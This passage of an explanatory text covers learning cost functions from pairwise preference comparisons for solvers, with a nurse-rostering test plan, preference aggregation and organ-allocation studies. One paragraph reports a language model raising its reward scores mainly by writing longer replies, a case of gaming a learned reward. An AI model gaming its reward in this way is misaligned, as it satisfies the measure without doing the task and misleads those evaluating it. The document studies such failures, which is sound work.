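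This second problem matters less for a solver. According to the same paper, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one for choosing among finished replies. Similarly, an exact solver will find the best roster as long as the learned cost ranks the rosters correctly. The exception is a solver with a stopping tolerance. If the learned cost puts all good rosters between 100 and 100.5, a solver that stops within 1% of the optimum may return any of them.

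In other respects, a solver is a harder test than picking from 16 replies, because it searches far more candidates and is more likely to find one with a badly wrong score. The correlation for a planner is therefore probably lower than the 0.70 to 0.87 reported. Wen and colleagues found that the best type of test pair depends on how strong the optimisation is. For picking the best reply, accuracy at telling middling replies from poor ones predicted results best. For reinforcement learning, which they ran without a penalty on moving away from the original model, accuracy at telling very good replies from middling ones was more informative. This supports testing a learned cost on close pairs near the optimum. They also found that, for the same labelling effort, a test set with more replies to each request predicted results better.

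Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Shang and colleagues show that misordering two replies usually does little damage if both score below the language model's current average, because training moves the model away from both. A version of accuracy that ignored these errors usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy, though its correlation also stayed below 0.4. A planner could similarly ignore errors between two rosters that both have a higher learned cost than the existing one, because the solver will choose neither. But this would hide the serious error of giving an excellent roster a higher learned cost than the existing one.

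Inspecting the solutions can reveal problems that accuracy does not measure. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a reward model with a higher benchmark score did not necessarily lead to better results after training. A language model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores mainly by writing longer replies, while reply length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. A planner can make the same check by comparing the average overtime, broken weekends and other features of the solver's rosters with those of the existing rosters.

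### A test plan for a new application

Suppose a hospital has ten wards, each with its own head nurse, and planners who write the rosters by hand. The hospital has kept the staffing needs, leave requests and final rosters for the past twelve months, which gives 120 ward-months, each of which is one problem instance.

Before asking real nurses any questions, the hospital can run the whole process with simulated nurses on the first six months of data. Some simulated nurses should have preferences that the model cannot fully represent, such as a threshold on broken weekends, and all should make mistakes at a realistic rate. The hospital increases the number of questions until adding more no longer reduces regret by a worthwhile amount. Suppose this happens at 40 questions per nurse.

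| Months | Purpose | Answers per nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Training | 40 |
| 7 | Choosing the model and its settings | 10 |
| 8–12 | Accuracy on random pairs | 10 |
| 8–12 | Accuracy on close pairs near the optimum | 10 |
| 8–12 | Repeats of test questions, with the sides swapped | 10 |
| 8–12 | Blind comparison with the handwritten roster | 5 |
| 8–12 | Blind comparison with a solver using hand-set weights | 5 |

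Each nurse answers 90 questions, which takes an hour and a half at one minute each, ideally spread over several sessions. All the questions about one ward-month stay in the same part of the data, because otherwise the same roster could appear in both training and test pairs and make the test too easy. The hospital uses month 7 to choose between training runs without touching the test data. The test months come last because the hospital will use the learned cost on future months.

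Splitting the answers by month shows how well the learned cost function predicts new answers from the same nurses. If the hospital also wants to use the function for nurses who have answered no questions, it should train the model ten more times, each time leaving out one nurse's answers and testing on them. Much lower accuracy in this test means that the nurses' preferences differ.

The hospital should compare the learned model's accuracy with that of random non-negative weights, the hand-set weights and a simple rule such as "less overtime is better". The answers to the repeated questions give an upper limit on accuracy. If the model correctly predicted 65 of 100 answers on close pairs, the 95% confidence interval would be about 55% to 74%, which is narrow enough to rule out guessing but not to choose between two similar models.

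The blind comparisons include rosters optimised with hand-set weights as well as handwritten rosters, because a solver may beat a handwritten roster with almost any reasonable objective. If the rosters from the learned cost beat only the handwritten ones, the improvement came from the solver, and the hospital did not need to learn a cost. Both solvers should have the same constraints and running time. The hospital allocation experiment described earlier did not include a solver with hand-set weights.

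Nurses compare the learned cost blind with each competitor 50 times, once for each ward-month in the test. If the learned cost wins 35 comparisons, the interval for its win rate is 56% to 81%. This is slightly too narrow because each nurse supplied five of the answers. With a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same nurse, the 50 answers carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 54% to 82%. The hospital should also look at the wins for each nurse, because the learned cost could win 35 comparisons by winning three or four out of five with every nurse, or by winning all five with half the nurses and two out of five with the rest.

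Preferences and circumstances change, so the hospital needs a rule for when to collect new training comparisons. Each month, every head nurse could make one blind comparison between the roster from the learned cost and the one from the hand-set weights, which gives 50 answers every five months. The hospital could collect new training comparisons whenever the learned cost's roster has won 27 or fewer of the last 50. If nurses still prefer that roster 70% of the time, a given set of 50 answers triggers the rule by chance about 1% of the time. If nurses now choose each roster equally often, the rule is triggered 76% of the time.

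Changes that call for new questions straight away include a new shift pattern, a new head nurse, more manual corrections, and solver rosters with more overtime or broken weekends than any in the training data. The hospital can then add the old test answers to the training data, but it will need answers about new months for the next test.

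## Combining the preferences of several people

A cost function learned from one head nurse represents only that nurse's priorities. If a hospital wants one cost function for all ten wards, it has to combine the answers of ten nurses who may disagree. It can fit a single cost function to everyone's answers, or fit one per person and average them. It can also let the nurses vote on finished rosters instead of using a shared cost function.

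### Pooling, averaging and voting

Suppose two nurses, Amy and Ben, judge rosters on overtime and broken weekends, each scaled from 0 to 1. Roster X = (0, 1) has no overtime but the most broken weekends, Y = (1, 0) is the reverse, and Z = (0.4, 0.4) has some of each. Amy's weights are (0.9, 0.1) and Ben's are (0.2, 0.8), so their averaged weights are (0.55, 0.45).

| Roster | Amy's cost | Ben's cost | Cost with averaged weights |
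|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Y | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

Amy ranks roster X first and Ben ranks roster Y first, but roster Z has the lowest cost under the averaged weights. When each person's cost function is a weighted sum, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the costs, so this method finds the roster with the lowest total cost across everyone.

A vote would not single out Z, because nobody puts it first and Amy and Ben disagree about every pair of rosters, which makes every pairwise vote a tie. Ben would lose only 0.2 by moving from Y to Z but 0.6 by moving from Y to X, and this difference is missing from their rankings.

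Voting and averaging can also pick different winners. If two nurses had weights of (0.7, 0.3) and Ben were the third, X would win a majority vote against either alternative. The averaged weights would still pick Z, with a cost of 0.40 against 0.47 for X, because Ben dislikes X much more than the other two dislike Z.

Averaging only makes sense if everyone's costs are on the same scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people who answer more consistently get larger weights. If Amy's fitted weights were (9, 1) only because she answered more consistently, the average with Ben's would be (4.6, 0.9), and X would win. Rescaling each person's weights to add up to one prevents this, but it is one of several conventions. Zilberstein and colleagues describe dividing each person's weights by the square root of the sum of their squares. With six criteria, someone who cares about all of them equally then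 has 2.4 times the total weight of someone who cares about only one. We cannot tell from the comparisons which convention is right, because they contain no information about how one person's costs compare with another's.

The option with the lowest average cost can also have very unequal costs for different people. If Z were (0.6, 0.6), the averaged weights would pick X, which has a cost of 0.8 for Ben. A planner who wants to protect the worst-off person can instead minimise the highest individual cost, which would pick Z. But this rule depends just as much on everyone's costs being on a common scale, and one person with extreme preferences can determine the result.

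Fitting a separate cost function for each person takes dozens of answers per person, while a pooled fit can use a few answers from each of many people. Voting needs no fitted model, but people have to vote again for every new problem, and majority preferences can form a cycle when there are three or more voters.

### What a pooled fit learns

When answers from several people are pooled, the training loss implicitly determines how their preferences are combined. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study answers that depend on *hidden context*, which is information the model does not record, such as who gave the answer. Assuming that each option has its own score, that respondents compare all pairs equally often, and that there is unlimited data, they prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An option's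 Borda count is the average probability that it wins against the other options.

This rule takes little account of how much people care. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for four in five users and raises it by 20 for the fifth. Mentioning it would raise average utility by 3.2 units, but users would choose the response without it in 80% of comparisons.

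Random errors can carry information about strength of preference, because people make more of them when they care less. If Amy and Ben never make mistakes, a pooled fit gives X, Y and Z the same cost. If their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with the costs in the table, Z wins 52% of its comparisons, X 50% and Y 47%, the same order as the averaged costs. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled order matches average utility when hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every option. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons.

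A Borda ranking also depends on which options are in the pool. If the three nurses, two with weights of (0.7, 0.3) and Ben, each compare every pair once, X wins four of its six comparisons and Z wins three, so the pooled fit ranks X first. Suppose two more rosters, (0.45, 0.45) and (0.5, 0.5), are added. Nobody would choose either, because Z is better on both criteria. But Z now wins nine of its twelve comparisons and X wins eight, so the pooled fit ranks Z first.

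Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count can give people a reason to misreport their preferences. A nurse who wants X to win can falsely claim to prefer Y to Z. Averaging has the same weakness. If Amy claimed weights of (1, 0), X would tie with Z.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. In one version, option A has an average score μ(A) and a spread σ(A), and the loss when A beats B is

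−log Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) ).

This is the probit loss with a spread that can differ between options. A large spread suggests that people disagree about an option, and the spread does not shrink as answers accumulate.

The researchers tested this method on comparisons of chatbot replies, half of which people had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The fitted averages explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness answers and 77% for the harmlessness answers, but only 53% for both together, so the method detected the mixture. An ordinary pooled model scored a harmful reply higher than a safe one in 25% of test cases designed to elicit harmful replies. Another version of the method reduced this to 13% when the researchers used a score near the bottom of each reply's range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.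 Without that cautious scoring, the new models scored harmful replies higher more often than the ordinary model did.

A hospital rarely needs to infer hidden context, because it can record who answered each question. It can then fit separate models or include the person's role in the context.

### Six outcomes of heart transplantation

In the heart transplant study mentioned earlier, Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 volunteers' fitted weights to obtain an objective for allocating donor hearts in the United States. They worked with clinical experts to choose six outcomes of the whole system:

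- years of life gained per donor heart, compared with staying on the waiting list
- one-year survival among waiting patients who do not receive a transplant
- the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from economically distressed communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match, because they have blood type O or antibodies against many donors
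- the average distance a heart travels

Each question showed two sets of these figures and the differences between them. In one question, option B had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than option A, but also 95 fewer transplants.

The volunteers answered between 17 and 74 questions each. Fourteen had doctorates, and fifteen lived in the north-eastern United States. Another 22 people quit after an average of about eight questions, and the researchers excluded them. If people quit because they found the trade-offs confusing or objectionable, the results leave out the preferences that would be hardest to model.

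The 80% accuracy reported earlier excludes "too close to call" answers, and including them lowers it to 75.8%. Accuracy on the clear answers rises to 93.6% if wrong predictions count as correct when the fitted utilities differ by 0.1 or less. This standard is generous because it excuses mistakes on the pairs that are hardest to order. The researchers did not report how well equal weights, or choosing the option with more years of life, would have predicted the same answers. The language models in the study became six to eight percentage points more accurate when the researchers also gave them the weighted sum's predictions, but they still did not match its accuracy.

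### From average weights to a transplant policy

A transplant policy has to assign each heart when it becomes available, without knowing which hearts and patients will come next. Zilberstein and colleagues first used an integer program to find the best allocation in hindsight for January to March 2019, according to the average weights. They then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions. The resulting policy ranks waiting patients by their predicted gain in years of life, plus a correction the network learned for the other outcomes.

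They tested the policy in a simulation of April to December 2019, based on real patient and donor records. The table compares it with the current US rules, with a *greedy* rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life, and with the best allocation in hindsight.

| Outcome | Mean weight (standard deviation) | Current rules | Greedy | Optimised | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
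| Life-years gained per heart | 0.37 (0.17) | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waiting-list survival | 0.28 (0.20) | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 (0.09) | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 0.09 (0.08) | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 0.10 (0.16) | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 (0.04) | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
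| Average utility | – | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of hindsight utility | – | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimised policy is better than the current rules on every outcome except distance, which rises by 20%. But most of the gain did not require anyone's weights. The greedy rule does not use the survey and still reaches 0.92 of the hindsight utility, because it concentrates on the outcome that people weighted most. The weights and the optimisation mainly improved fairness. The optimised policy gives both disadvantaged groups more transplants than the greedy rule does, and loses almost no years of life.

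The ratios also depend on where each outcome's scale starts, because adding a constant to every policy's utility would change them. Measuring the share of the gap between the current rules and hindsight that each policy closes avoids this problem. The greedy rule closes 77% of the gap and the optimised policy 84%. A fairer test of the survey would include a policy optimised for equal weights, or for weights a committee had chosen.

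The current rules may also look worse than they are. They sort patients into 68 tiers by urgency, blood type and distance, and were not designed to maximise this utility. Their largest deficit is in years of life, which the study estimated with statistical models. The greedy rule and the optimised policy both choose patients partly by these estimates, and the simulation used the same models to value transplants that never took place. If a solver favours patients whose benefit the models overestimate, the simulation therefore cannot show that the real benefit is smaller. The models' data ran from 1987 to 2022, which includes the test period.

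The average weights are uncertain too. With 26 people, the standard errors for the two largest weights are about 0.03 and 0.04, so another similar group might have weighted years of life and waiting-list survival equally. The standard deviation of the weight on hard-to-match patients is larger than its mean, so a few people probably weighted this outcome heavily while most gave it very little weight. In this simulation, the precise weight on waiting-list survival may not matter much, because all four allocations achieved nearly the same survival.

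Nobody asked the respondents whether they preferred the optimised policy. This would have been easy to test, because each policy can be summarised by six figures in the format the respondents had already used. A blind choice between the optimised policy's figures and the greedy rule's would have shown whether people valued the extra fairness.

### Kidney exchange

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked people to compare patients. In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors with each other. An integer program usually looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. If several sets tie for the most, details of the solver determine who gets a kidney.

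The researchers asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk which characteristics an allocation policy should consider. Age, health-related behaviour and general health were the most popular answers, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. The researchers turned these into eight patient profiles. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Another 289 people then compared all 28 pairs of profiles.

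A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to all 8,092 answers gave the young, healthy, light drinker a score of 1. The same patient with skin cancer scored 0.24, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer scored 0.003. These scores are exponentials of negative costs, so the odds that people prefer one patient to another equal the ratio of their scores. Everyone compared every pair and each profile had its own score, as in Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem, so the model ranks the profiles by win rate.

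The researchers also fitted a weighted sum of the three characteristics. The published table seems to attach its scores to the wrong profiles, because multiplying the effects of the separate characteristics gives the right scores only if the scores are put in a different order. In that order, the weighted sum ranks all eight profiles the same way as the direct fit.

Freedman and colleagues' program first found the largest possible number of transplants, then maximised the total score with that number as a constraint, so the scores could not reduce the number of transplants. This restriction is sensible because, as they point out, nobody had compared groups of different sizes. A score of 1 against 0.24 means that about 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second, not that saving the first is worth as much as saving four patients like the second.

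In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients received a match with or without the scores. With the scores, patients with the top profile were nearly twice as likely to be matched as those with the bottom profile. The change mostly affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types, because the others usually found a match anyway. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers between 1 and 0.993 made almost no difference, because once the number of transplants is fixed, the program often chooses between one patient and another, and that choice depends only on which patient ranks higher.

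Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and do not recommend using their scores in a real exchange. They say a real system would need expert advice and the involvement of patients, donors and hospital staff. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), considers the case where people's preferences differ.

### Asking about decisions or about outcomes

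Zilberstein and colleagues object to asking people which patient should receive an organ, because it treats the means of allocation as its ends. They think people should say what they want the system to achieve and leave the choice of patients to optimisation. The US national transplant network also asked about means when it set priorities for lungs, inviting the public to compare characteristics such as blood type and distance and say which should matter more.

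The effects of a priority rule are hard to foresee from individual cases. Someone may always favour the sicker of two patients without realising that, over thousands of transplants, this lowers the total years of life gained. The respondents in Freedman and colleagues' study could not have known that their choices would mostly affect patients with particular blood types. Preferences about outcomes can also still be used when organ supply or medical treatment changes.

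Zilberstein and colleagues also argue that comparing patients does not provide an objective for optimising a policy. This claim is too strong, since the kidney study used its scores directly in an integer program. But the program used the scores only to break ties, because comparisons of two patients cannot show how to weigh one patient against several.

Outcome figures also have weaknesses. Two policies could have the same six averages even though one of them refused hearts to former smokers. Someone who thinks that refusal unfair could not say so in Zilberstein and colleagues' survey, because the objection is to how the system treats a person, not to its overall results. Designers also have a lot of influence because they choose the outcomes, and turning outcome preferences into decisions requires a simulator that people trust.

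No study has asked the same people to compare both whole solutions and individual decisions, and then compared the resulting policies. For most scheduling problems, it is natural to ask about whole solutions, because the solver can work out the individual decisions. A head nurse who compares two rosters sees how all the shifts fit together, which she would not see if asked whether Amy or Ben should have Saturday off. Rules about how to treat individuals, such as a ban on considering a particular characteristic, can then be added as constraints.

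### Do moral judgements fit a cost function?

A deeper objection is that people do not make moral choices by adding up costs. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. Half used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, and some counted children only if they were young. Others settled hard cases on a single feature. Most liked the idea of giving each feature a weight but could not say what the weights should be.

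Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. Keswani and colleagues also argue that some reasons do not fit easily into a utility function, such as the view that a patient's past misconduct should count against them whatever it implies about the future. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) raises similar concerns about unstable preferences and wrongly specified models. It notes that adaptive methods often assume that people's preferences take a particular form, to keep question selection manageable.

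Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, respond with a richer model for each person. The model first transforms each feature by a learned rule, which can depend on other features. For example, it could replace the number of dependents with "any" or "none". A fixed formula such as Bradley–Terry then combines the results. On kidney allocation choices, these models predicted people's answers at least as well as earlier models and were still simple enough to read. A cost function can therefore still be learned when preferences involve thresholds and interactions, but it should not be a weighted sum of raw features.

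Some of the rules people described are harder to accommodate. Several interviewees ignored small differences between patients. For example, someone might favour the patient who has waited longer if their waiting times differ by at least three years, and otherwise favour the one who would gain more years of life.

| Patient | Years waited | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 11 |
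| C | 0 | 12 |

This person prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. No cost function can reproduce this cycle, but that failure may be acceptable if the person sees the cycle and agrees that the rule needs changing.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), 17% of people's answers across 14 choices between patients went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for eight language models. When people could flip a coin instead of choosing, they did so at similar rates across the scenarios. This is hard to reconcile with models in which a tie means only that the two costs are close. It suggests that some people were reluctant to choose at all.

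The researchers also trained models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more. A decision tree predicted 78% of the choices, but only 64% when people could also choose a coin flip. A small neural network predicted 77% and 67%, and the best fine-tuned language model was about as accurate. Some drop is expected with three possible answers instead of two. The models were also given only the patients and not who was answering, so they made the same prediction for everyone and could not be right for all of them when people disagreed.

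The weighted sums in the heart study predicted most clear choices, which partly answers the objection. But the study's questions were about totals for a whole system, and choices between individual patients raise issues of blame and fairness that such totals leave out.

Freedman and colleagues reply more practically that they use their scores only where the existing program would choose arbitrarily. Without their imperfect model of people's values, the choice would depend on which solution the solver happened to return. This argument does not justify letting the same scores override medical need or reduce the number of transplants.

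Keswani and colleagues suggest combining surveys with short interviews and using citizens' assemblies, in which people discuss a policy before agreeing on it. Discussion would let people change their minds before their answers become fixed inputs to a model. Most of their interviewees thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 of the 20 urged caution and recommended substantial human oversight.

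Averaging hides disagreement that overseers need to see. After solving with averaged weights, a planner can calculate how much worse the solution is for each person than their own best one. In the original example, Z is 0.3 worse than X under Amy's cost function and 0.2 worse than Y under Ben's. If ten head nurses were compared this way and nine had a small loss but the tenth had a very large one, the hospital should talk to that nurse before using the roster.
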